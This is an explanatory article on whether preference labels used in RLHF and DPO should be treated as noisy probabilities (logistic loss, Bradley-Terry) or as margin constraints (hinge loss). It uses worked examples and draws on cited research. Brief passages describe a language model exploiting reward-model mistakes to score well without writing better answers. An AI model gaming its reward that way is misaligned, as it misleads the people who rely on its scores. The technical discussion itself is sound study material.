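# Human preference labels as noisy probabilities or as hard constraints in model training

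## What preference labels are and how models are trained on them

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgments of their answers, usually in the form of preference labels. A person, called an annotator, compares two responses to the same prompt (the user's request), and the label records which one they preferred. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to make the chatbot produce more answers like the preferred ones.

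The labels often conflict. One prompt in MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 response pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response runs to 356 words and lists factors to consider. The other takes 53 words and leaves the matter to personal preference. Suppose ten annotators compare the two, and seven prefer the short response while three prefer the long one. (MultiPref has four annotators per pair; ten makes the arithmetic easier.)

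If seven out of ten people prefer the shorter of two responses, a model might learn that the short response is better and the other three people chose badly. It might instead learn that a person picked at random has about a 70% chance of preferring the short one, or that the two groups want different kinds of answer and no single verdict suits both. Developers take a position on this, often without much discussion, when they choose a loss function, the formula for how badly a model fits its training data, which training tries to minimize.

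### How developers collect labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model built from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Each pair of responses in a ranking gives one label, so ranking four responses yields six labels and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI told the contractors to work out what the user meant, and to skip a prompt if its meaning was very unclear.

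Any two of these annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. The ten people judging the necklace answers split seven to three, so 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. This makes the necklace a more divisive case than the average InstructGPT comparison.

Many interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which loses information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that a plain comparison may hide how strong the preference was. Preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

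Partly for that reason, people no longer supply all the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 had about 260,000 preference pairs. A rule of thumb produced 125,000 of them, and an AI judge produced another 125,000. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses no new human labels and relies on a scoring model that others had released. Lambert writes that it is unknown how the latest commercial models mix human and AI labels. The same loss functions work for both kinds of label, but the puzzle of the seven and the three concerns human labels.

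### From labels to scores

Annotators can compare only the responses they are shown, but a chatbot will write millions of others. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the usual way to build one. Developers take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs the score.

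According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject, that number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The quantity that matters in training is the reward difference,

z = r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response).

The reward model orders a pair as the annotator did if z is positive, and the opposite way if z is negative. Adding five points to every score would not change any z, so preference labels can determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

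Training then adjusts the reward model so as to lower a loss that depends on z. Two such losses stand for the two main ways of reading a label (logarithms are natural):

| Reward difference z | Logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)) | Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

The hinge and logistic losses behave similarly when the model is badly wrong. At z = −2 both are large, and each further point in the wrong direction adds exactly 1 to the hinge loss and a little less than 1 to the logistic loss. At z = 0 the model scores the two responses equally, and both losses still push it to score the preferred one higher. The losses differ once the preferred response is ahead. The hinge loss reaches zero at a lead of 1 and stays there, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by at least that margin no longer affects training.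 The logistic loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so every pair continues to push its two scores apart, if only slightly.

The logistic loss treats preference labels as noisy probabilities. It follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of annotators who would prefer the first response equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. A score difference of 1 therefore predicts that about 73% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 3 predicts about 95%. InstructGPT's reward model used this loss, which remains the standard choice.

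The hinge loss is used when labels are read as hard constraints, an idea from older "max-margin" methods. A hard constraint is an ordering that the model must satisfy: for every label, z must be at least 1. This required lead is called the margin. In the necklace example, no pair of scores can satisfy every label, because seven labels require the short response to lead by 1 and three require the long response to lead by 1. Developers therefore soften the constraint by letting the model violate it with a penalty, called the hinge loss, equal to the shortfall, 1 − z, whenever z is below 1. "Hard" thus means that each label is treated as an ordering to get right, not that the trained model is guaranteed to get every ordering right.

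### From scores to a chatbot

A reward model only grades responses. To change the chatbot's responses, developers train the language model to produce ones that get higher grades. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training starts with a model that has usually learned to imitate good answers that people wrote. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in this stage. It then trained the reward model on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers of commercial systems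 usually repeat the process, collecting new labels and retraining as the model changes.

Left to chase the score alone, the language model may drift into strange territory. The reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, and far away from them its scores mean less, so the language model can end up exploiting its mistakes instead of writing better answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

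average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its starting probability. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models separate. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy, meaning the best possible set of response probabilities under this objective, is

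π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. To get π*, each starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. π* maximizes the objective because the objective for one prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the new model and π*. The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the new model equals π*.

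A small β can turn a modest gap in scores into near certainty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the odds favor the higher-scoring response by about 2.7 to 1, giving it 73% of the probability that the two share. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can become large ones in the chatbot. Training in practice only approximates the formula, because nobody can sum over every possible response to find Z(x), but the effect is in the same direction.

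In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula to solve for the reward. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of z. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers put the resulting expression for z into the logistic loss and train the language model on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

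The hinge loss can serve the same purpose. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it directly to the language model's log-probabilities, penalizing the model when the preferred response led by less than 1.0, and added a second term to keep the model near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that uses DPO's expression for the reward and shows how to select it with `loss_type="hinge"` in TRL, a software library for training language models. A developer can therefore switch between two views of what a human judgment means by changing one setting.

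### Why labels conflict

Most training pipelines have no way to record why the three annotators disagreed with the seven. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of one underlying truth. But people give opposite labels for at least four reasons, and all four could apply in the necklace example.

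Annotators may get tired, skim, or click the wrong button, and give a label they would change if they looked again. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of this inconsistency may not be carelessness, because someone with only a slight preference between two responses will also sometimes switch.

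The second reason is near-indifference. The two responses may be so close in quality that a careful annotator could choose either one, and looking harder won't settle the choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with RLHF on text, reports significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent, and notes that similar outputs in particular lack a clear right answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs, to about 85%. The hardest pairs compared two samples from the same model.

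Annotators sometimes disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one response the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displays a command line. Each response is sensible under a different reading of the prompt, so annotators who disagree may only have guessed differently about what the user meant. Similarly, the person who asked about the necklace might have wanted a quick answer or a buying guide. Annotators usually can't ask, because they are not the users who wrote the prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge of their own project.

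Finally, annotators may understand the prompt and read both responses carefully but still want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. Annotators may also differ in taste, such as whether they like long or short answers. Retraining the annotators or rewording the prompt wouldn't remove these disagreements, and it isn't obvious that they should be removed.

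These causes call for different remedies. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and arrived at a similar list of causes, divided somewhat differently. They suggest retraining annotators or giving them feedback to reduce errors, and reworking or filtering the data when items contain too little information to judge, as an ambiguous prompt would. But researchers can't tell the cause from a single label, or even from a seven-to-three split.

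Someone who reads labels as noisy probabilities counts the three dissenting labels toward the chance that an annotator prefers the long response, and a mistaken label counts as much as a deliberate one. If the labels are read as constraints instead, those three contradict the other seven, so whoever trains the model must either allow it to violate some of them at a penalty or decide before training which ones to drop.

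## The case for reading labels as noisy probabilities

People who read labels as noisy probabilities treat a preference label like one answer to an opinion poll. They think a good reward model should predict the poll's result, such as the 70% share for the short necklace answer.

### From handwriting and chess to reward models

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. A person who judges the same two specimens on different occasions gives different answers, so Thurstone inferred that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value. These fluctuations often reverse the order of two specimens that are close in quality, but rarely of two that are far apart. The share of judgments in favor of one specimen therefore indicates how far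 apart the two are. Thurstone modeled the fluctuations as a normal distribution.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a closely related model in 1928 to rank chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. As Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and assumed that player r beats player s with probability u_r/(u_r + u_s). A player of strength 7 would win 70% of games against one of strength 3. He then looked for the strengths that made a tournament's actual results most probable, a then-new method now called maximum likelihood. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently unaware of Zermelo's paper, and it now carries their names. Chess players' Elo ratings are also based on it.

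In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry model from the assumption that removing an option leaves the odds between the remaining options unchanged. If people offered three responses choose them in the proportions 7 to 3 to 1, then people offered only the first two should choose them 7 to 3. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects this derivation and many others. Another derivation requires a model to predict the right number of wins for every item. Among the models that do so, Bradley-Terry has the highest entropy (a measure of uncertainty), which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those totals.

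*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the model to train neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free labels computed from the true reward, depending on the robotics task. Human inconsistency therefore made learning less efficient on some tasks but didn't prevent it.

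### How random noise leads to the logistic loss

Suppose two responses have hidden scores s and t. In each comparison, an annotator perceives each score plus random noise, drawn separately for each response, and chooses the response whose perceived score is higher. Economists call this a random utility model. The model also needs a distribution for the noise.

The Bradley-Terry model follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological reason that Thompson and Singh gave for this choice in 1967. An impression will be roughly normal, as Thurstone supposed, if it is the average of many small stimuli, but it will often be roughly Gumbel if the strongest stimulus determines it.

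Write u = exp(s) and v = exp(t). With Gumbel noise, the chance that the first response's perceived value falls below x is exp(−u e^(−x)), and the chance for the second is exp(−v e^(−x)). For the first response to win with a value of x, it must land at x while the second lands below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

u e^(−x) exp(−u e^(−x)) × exp(−v e^(−x)) = [u/(u + v)] × (u + v) e^(−x) exp(−(u + v) e^(−x)).

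Everything after the square bracket is the density of another Gumbel variable, with strength u + v, so it adds up to 1 over all values of x. What is left is the probability that the first response wins:

u/(u + v) = exp(s)/(exp(s) + exp(t)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − t))).

This is Zermelo's formula for chess players, and also the logistic function of the score difference.

This reading doesn't require human noise to be exactly Gumbel. Hamilton and colleagues note that Thurstone's version, which assumes normal noise, usually gives a very similar fit. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that some other noise distributions give exactly the same probabilities as the Gumbel when only two items are compared, so pairwise labels can't be used to distinguish them.

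Under the model, the probability of a recorded label is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of log(1 + exp(−z)) over all labels, which is the logistic loss. A developer who minimizes it therefore finds, as Zermelo did, the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable. If the model predicts a share q for the short necklace answer, the probability of seven labels for that answer and three against is proportional to q⁷(1 − q)³. This is largest at q = 0.7, where the short answer's reward exceeds the other's by the log-odds of the split, about 0.85.

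### Mistakes on easy comparisons

Gumbel noise accounts well for near-indifference but less well for someone clicking the wrong button, because it makes errors very rare when the score difference is large. At a difference of 10, about one annotator in 22,000 would choose the worse response under this model, but people make mistakes far more often than that, even on easy comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the predicted probability becomes

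0.9 × 1/(1 + exp(−z)) + 0.05,

which always stays between 5% and 95%. Suppose an annotator misclicks on a pair where the reward model strongly and correctly favors the other response, so that z = −10. The plain logistic loss for that label is about 10. With the constant error rate it is about 3, and it can hardly grow further however confident the model becomes, so one slip has much less power to drag the scores together. Christiano and colleagues listed this among the changes that early experiments had found helpful. They later removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed, but the error rate was not one of those parts, so its separate effect is unclear.

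### What the model assumes

The derivation gives each response a single score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, which people sometimes have. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, describes cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A because different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide the first comparison, brevity the second and tone the third.

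A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that cycles in the labels often arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one independent label, a quarter of such trios will form a cycle. The model allows for this and requires only that cycles in the two directions be equally likely. Cycles in the vote shares are a harder problem for the model. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, training gives all three the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and loses a real pattern in what people said. Still, a developer who needs one ranking must break the cycle somewhere, and a tie at least favors none of the three responses.

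The model also assumes that only the difference between scores matters, which requires the noise to be equally large everywhere. Thurstone treated the equal-noise version of his law as the crudest of five and wrote that the assumption "should not be made without experimental test." *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that if some prompts produce noisier judgments than others, labels reveal only the score gap divided by the size of the noise. A gap of 2 on a prompt with doubled noise and a gap of 1 on an ordinary prompt both produce a vote share of 73%. This doesn't change the ranking of responses to a single prompt, because every gap is divided by the same number. But equal reward differences on different prompts may not reflect equal differences in quality. If the noise differs between responses, developers can use a fuller version of Thurstone's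 model, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does by learning both an average and a spread for each response.

A subtler problem arises when preferences are nearly unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a dataset in which 99% of people prefer A to C and only 2% prefer C to B. They imagine two training runs that differ slightly, so that one reward model learns 99.99% for the first pair and the other learns 98.01%. Neither is far from the data. But 99.99% corresponds to a score difference of 9.21 and 98.01% to one of 3.90, while C trails B by 3.89 in both. The first model therefore puts A ahead of B by 5.32 points and predicts that 99.5% of people will prefer it, whereas the second puts them level and predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own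 formula gives 99.5%, so the effect is larger than stated.)

Switching to normal noise wouldn't remove this sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that it arises in any smooth model whose probabilities depend only on score differences and range from 0 to 1. The better reply is that the prediction for A and B was little more than an extrapolation. Ten annotators would be unanimous 82% of the time even if the true share were 98.01%, so a modest number of labels can't show how extreme a strong preference is. Labels that compare A with B directly would make the prediction more precise. Developers can also discourage extreme scores by penalizing large weights in the network, as Christiano and colleagues did.

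The assumption that annotators are interchangeable is harder to defend. Thurstone thought it safe to extend his law from one observer to a group "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices." A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied the simplest version of the law to a group's rankings of nationalities, a subject on which prejudices are very likely.

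*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) more realistically assumes that each annotator has their own hidden scores and that the vote share is the average of their individual probabilities. These averages may not fit the model even when each annotator's own probabilities do. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A to B with 90% probability and B to C with 90% probability, while the other half choose at random. The vote share is then 70% for A over B and 70% for B over C. Any single set of scores that matches those two figures must predict 84% for A over C, but the actual share is 74%.

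The economist Daniel McFadden's work suggests a reply. As he recalled in Access Magazine, a population with a distribution of tastes will produce predictable choice probabilities, and in the 1970s he used this idea to model how people in Pittsburgh chose to travel. On this reading, the "noise" includes real differences between people. The three annotators who like the long necklace answer may not have made a mistake, and the 70% describes how tastes are split in the population. Developers can also partly relax the assumption. Liu and colleagues describe a version in which each annotator has a reliability parameter, so some annotators' choices follow the scores more closely than others'.

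This preserves the meaning of vote shares, but it doesn't support the claim that one set of scores can reproduce them. Developers also can't easily recover the separate groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that labels on pairs can't identify the different types of annotator behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

### When no set of scores fits

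Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the assumption that true scores exist. They start from the recorded labels and ask which vote shares a Bradley-Terry model can represent. For the model to represent them, each response must have a positive number h such that, for every pair annotators compare, the odds of preferring the first response to the second equal h(first)/h(second). The score is then the logarithm of h.

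With two responses, some values of h always reproduce the odds, unless the vote is unanimous. With three, such values may not exist, because the odds for two of the pairs determine the odds for the third. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short necklace answer to the long one (odds of 7 to 3), 75% prefer the long answer to a rambling one (3 to 1), and 87.5% prefer the short answer to the rambling one (7 to 1). Setting h to 7 for the short answer, 3 for the long one and 1 for the rambling one reproduces all three odds, and the scores are 1.95, 1.10 and 0.

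A second example replaces the rambling answer with a copy of the long one that contains a spelling mistake. Again 70% prefer the short answer to the long one. The mistake is too small to change anyone's mind about length, so 70% also prefer the short answer to the misspelled copy. But 90% prefer the correct long answer to the misspelled one, since the two differ in nothing else. These preferences are sensible and contain no cycle. Yet under the condition, odds of 7 to 3 and 9 to 1 require odds of 21 to 1 for the short answer over the misspelled copy, which is a vote share of about 95%, not 70%. The condition fails because, in the model, near-unanimity can only come from a large gap in score, whereas here the gap is small but easy to see.

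Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees the condition. If the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a good generator and a bad one, the vote shares always fit a Bradley-Terry model. They warn about datasets in which someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one, for example by correcting its spelling. They acknowledge that independence may be difficult to check in a large collection of text.

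Their other main theorem covers what happens when the condition fails. If a share p of annotators prefer the first response and the model predicts q, the average logistic loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q).

H(p) is the entropy of the vote, which depends only on how divided people are. For a 70–30 split it is 0.61, and no scores can bring the loss below that. KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares, and it is the only part of the loss that training can change. Given enough data and successful optimization, training therefore brings the predicted shares as close to the real ones as the reward model can express, where closeness is measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

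If annotators compare all three pairs of necklace answers equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model looks like this:

| Comparison | Actual vote share | Closest Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short over long | 70% | 58% |
| Short over misspelled | 70% | 82% |
| Long over misspelled | 90% | 78% |

Each prediction is off by about 12 percentage points, though the model orders every pair here as the majority does. Halpern and colleagues explain that under these conditions the model ranks responses by their average vote share (the Borda rule), so its order doesn't always match the majority's.

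This theorem is the best defense of the view. The derivation of the logistic loss assumes single scores, equal noise and interchangeable annotators, but the theorem holds without these assumptions. However the labels were produced, training on them targets the best single-score summary of how annotators voted, including their mistakes. Showing that the assumptions are false therefore shows that the summary will be imperfect, not that the scores are meaningless.

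Pukdee and colleagues checked this on artificial preferences over 16 items. They built one set that fitted the model and another that didn't, but both had the same closest approximation under the model. As the number of labels grew from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached that approximation in both cases. The average error in predicted vote shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model fitted, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it didn't, because more labels don't make the closest approximation any more accurate.

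The accuracy of the approximation also depends on which pairs developers ask about. Suppose annotators compare the short and long necklace answers only with the misspelled copy. The model can then match both recorded vote shares exactly, with odds of 7 to 3 for the short answer and 9 to 1 for the long one. Under the model, those odds imply that 79% of people prefer the long answer to the short one, but only 30% do.

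## The case for reading labels as constraints with a margin

People who read labels as constraints take a preference label to mean that one response belongs above another, and they judge a reward model by whether it puts new pairs in the right order. If the short necklace answer belongs above the long one, the model should score it clearly higher. It doesn't matter to them whether the scores imply that 70% or 95% of people would prefer the short answer.

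### From separating classes to ranking pairs

The idea comes from support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes, such as images of two different digits. Each example is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and the method looks for a flat boundary with one class on each side. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, but not all will work on new examples. A solution from 1965 was to choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

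Only the examples closest to this boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies, so deleting all the others would leave it unchanged. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gives a reason to expect such a boundary to work on new data. If the boundary separates the training examples without error, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The paper reports that this ratio can be as low as 3% on real problems.

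In their 1999 paper *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer turned ranking into a classification problem. They subtracted the features of one item in a pair from those of the other, and trained a support vector machine to predict from the difference which item ranked higher.

Three years later Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used this approach to learn from people's clicks. One user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked on the first, third and seventh results. Someone who reads from the top and clicks on the seventh result has probably seen and passed over the second, fourth, fifth and sixth, so Joachims recorded that the seventh belonged above each of those four, and the third above the second. The clicks don't show that the chosen pages were good, because a better one may have been further down than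 the user looked. After a couple of hundred training examples, his ranking SVM gave one group of users better results than Google did.

### The hard-margin problem

Suppose a reward model knows two features of every response, accuracy and brevity, and scores a response as

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity.

(The last layer of a neural reward model also computes a weighted sum, but of features that the network has learned.) Training has to find the two weights. The hard-margin problem is to

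minimize ½(w₁² + w₂²), subject to z ≥ 1 for every label,

where z is the reward difference, as before. In words, the model should use the smallest weights that give every preferred response a lead of at least 1.

The weights should be small because large ones can increase a lead without improving the model. Doubling both weights, for example, doubles every z but changes no ordering. The lead should therefore be measured relative to the size of the weights, and the solution to the hard-margin problem makes the smallest such lead as large as possible. As before, this gives the widest gap, here between preferred and rejected responses.

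Here are three labels that agree with one another and a fourth to add later. Each difference is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's.

| Label | Difference in accuracy | Difference in brevity | Constraint | z when w₁ = w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ ≥ 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | w₂ ≥ 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −w₁ ≥ 1 | −1 |

The first two labels require each weight to be at least 1. Setting both to exactly 1 also satisfies the third label, so the solution is 1 and 1. Weights of 2 and 1 would satisfy all three labels too, but the sum of their squares is 5 rather than 2. The trained model can order pairs that nobody has labeled. For example, if one response is one point more accurate but two points less brief than another, the model ranks it below the other response.

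### What happens when labels conflict

The fourth label comes from a second annotator, who prefers the other response in the first pair. This label requires w₁ to be at most −1, but the first label requires it to be at least 1. No weights satisfy both, so the hard-margin problem has no solution.

One way out would be to look for the weights that violate the fewest labels. That problem is NP-hard, as Joachims notes for rankings and Cortes and Vapnik for classes, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They therefore let each label i fall short of its required lead by an amount ξᵢ, called slack, and charge for it:

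minimize ½(w₁² + w₂²) + C × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ + ξ₄), subject to zᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The number C sets the price of a shortfall. For any given weights, the cheapest choice is to make each ξᵢ as small as the constraints allow. If zᵢ is at least 1, no slack is necessary and ξᵢ is 0. Otherwise ξᵢ must be 1 − zᵢ. In both cases ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − zᵢ), which is the hinge loss. Substituting it removes the constraints altogether:

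minimize ½(w₁² + w₂²) + C × [the sum of max(0, 1 − zᵢ) over all labels].

With C = 10, the best weights in the example are still 1 and 1. Lowering w₁ would reduce the shortfall on the fourth label by exactly as much as it increased the shortfall on the first, and it would also violate the third. The model's ordering therefore stays the same, and the fourth label falls 2 short of the required lead, which raises the quantity to minimize from 1 to 21. Without the third label, the first and fourth would cancel out, and the best value of w₁ would be 0.

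The total hinge loss is at least the number of labels the model gets wrong, because each of those has a z below 0 and so adds more than 1 to the loss. Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the number of mistakes. But the loss also depends on the size of each violation, so one large violation can outweigh several small ones. A single label with z = −9 adds as much to the loss as ten labels with z = 0.

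### Why the margin can't be zero

Even if only the order matters, it is not enough to require that the preferred response not score lower than the rejected one. The hinge loss for that requirement is max(0, −z), where z is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A model that gives every response the same score, most simply by setting every weight to zero, has z = 0 on every pair and a total loss of zero, which no other model can beat. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) excludes such losses from its analysis because a model that scores everything equally is consistent with any ranking.

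The logistic loss avoids the problem without an explicit margin because it is still decreasing at z = 0. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) requires every loss function it studies to decrease at z = 0, so that training moves a tied pair in the right direction.

Any positive margin would rule out the solution that gives every response the same score, and the choice of 1 is largely a convention. Ge and colleagues point out that if the scores order every pair correctly, multiplying them by a large enough number makes every lead at least 1. The size of the margin matters when the scale of the scores is fixed, as it is when the score is a language model's log-probability.

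### From route planning to language models

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) used margins to learn rewards for mobile robots. An expert can easily draw a good route on a map but finds it hard to say how much each slope or patch of vegetation should count against a route. The method therefore learned these penalties from example routes. It required the expert's route to score higher than every alternative, by a margin that grew with how far the alternative departed from it. There are too many alternatives to list, but the slack depends only on the one with the highest score after adding its margin, which an ordinary route planner can find. The method learned to follow roads in a part of the map it hadn't trained on from one example that kept to a road, and it learned to stay out of sight from another that took a more concealed route.

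RLHF also learns a reward first and then looks for behavior that scores well. But a planner can maximize the reward for a route directly, because that reward is a sum over the places the route passes through, whereas nobody can search all possible chatbot responses that way.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the search by applying the hinge loss to the language model itself. The language model wrote eight summaries of each Reddit post, and a separate ranking model, trained on about 64,000 human preferences, compared them in a knockout tournament. The hinge loss required the winner of each comparison to be at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the loser. Since every summary except the overall winner loses exactly once, the constraints for one post can't form a cycle. Human annotators may have disagreed about which summaries were better, but the hinge loss used only the ranking model's choices.

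People preferred these summaries to those of an earlier RLHF model 66% of the time, although the new model had about 770 million parameters and the older one 6 billion. The experiment shows that a max-margin method can compete with RLHF while being simpler to run, but it doesn't show that the hinge loss was responsible for the preference. The new summaries were a little longer (37 words on average against 33), and the two systems did about equally well on summaries of similar length. The preference also fell to 56%, which wasn't a statistically significant lead, when a reward model that scored summaries one at a time replaced the ranking model.

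Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, simplified the method further by dropping the second term that kept the model near its starting point. They also divided each response's log-probability by its length. With a margin of 0.5, the preferred of two 100-token responses must then be e⁵⁰ times as probable as the other (tokens are words or pieces of words). Performance improved as they raised the margin from a low value, then declined as they raised it further. They suggest that with a large margin the model keeps training on too many pairs, so it overfits or learns to exploit flaws in the data.

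### Arguments about noise and stopping

Herbrich and colleagues called their approach "distribution independent", in contrast to statistical models. Treating labels as constraints requires only a list of pairs and a way to count the ones in the wrong order, without the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about how annotators' impressions fluctuate. Tang and colleagues likewise treat each label as an example to classify, with the first response either better or worse, and derive a family of losses without assuming anything about where the labels come from.

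This advantage is smaller than it seems. The logistic loss belongs to the same family, and the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues in the previous section shows that it has a clear target even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. The hinge loss also shares the logistic loss's strongest assumption, that each response has a single score. Herbrich and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible guesses about individual pairs may form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The hinge loss penalizes a shortfall of 3 three times as much as a shortfall of 1 because this makes the problem easy to solve, not because anyone has found that annotators care about mistakes in that proportion.

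A stronger argument is that the hinge loss is zero once z reaches the margin, so the pair no longer affects training. When every label on a pair agrees, the logistic loss keeps falling as z grows and reaches its minimum only at infinity. In DPO, which has no separate reward model, z equals β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, so an infinite z means giving the rejected response zero probability. This is true for every value of β, so β no longer keeps the model near its starting point on that pair. Tang and colleagues describe this as a known failure of DPO and note that losses with a fast-decaying tail, such as the hinge loss, reduce it.

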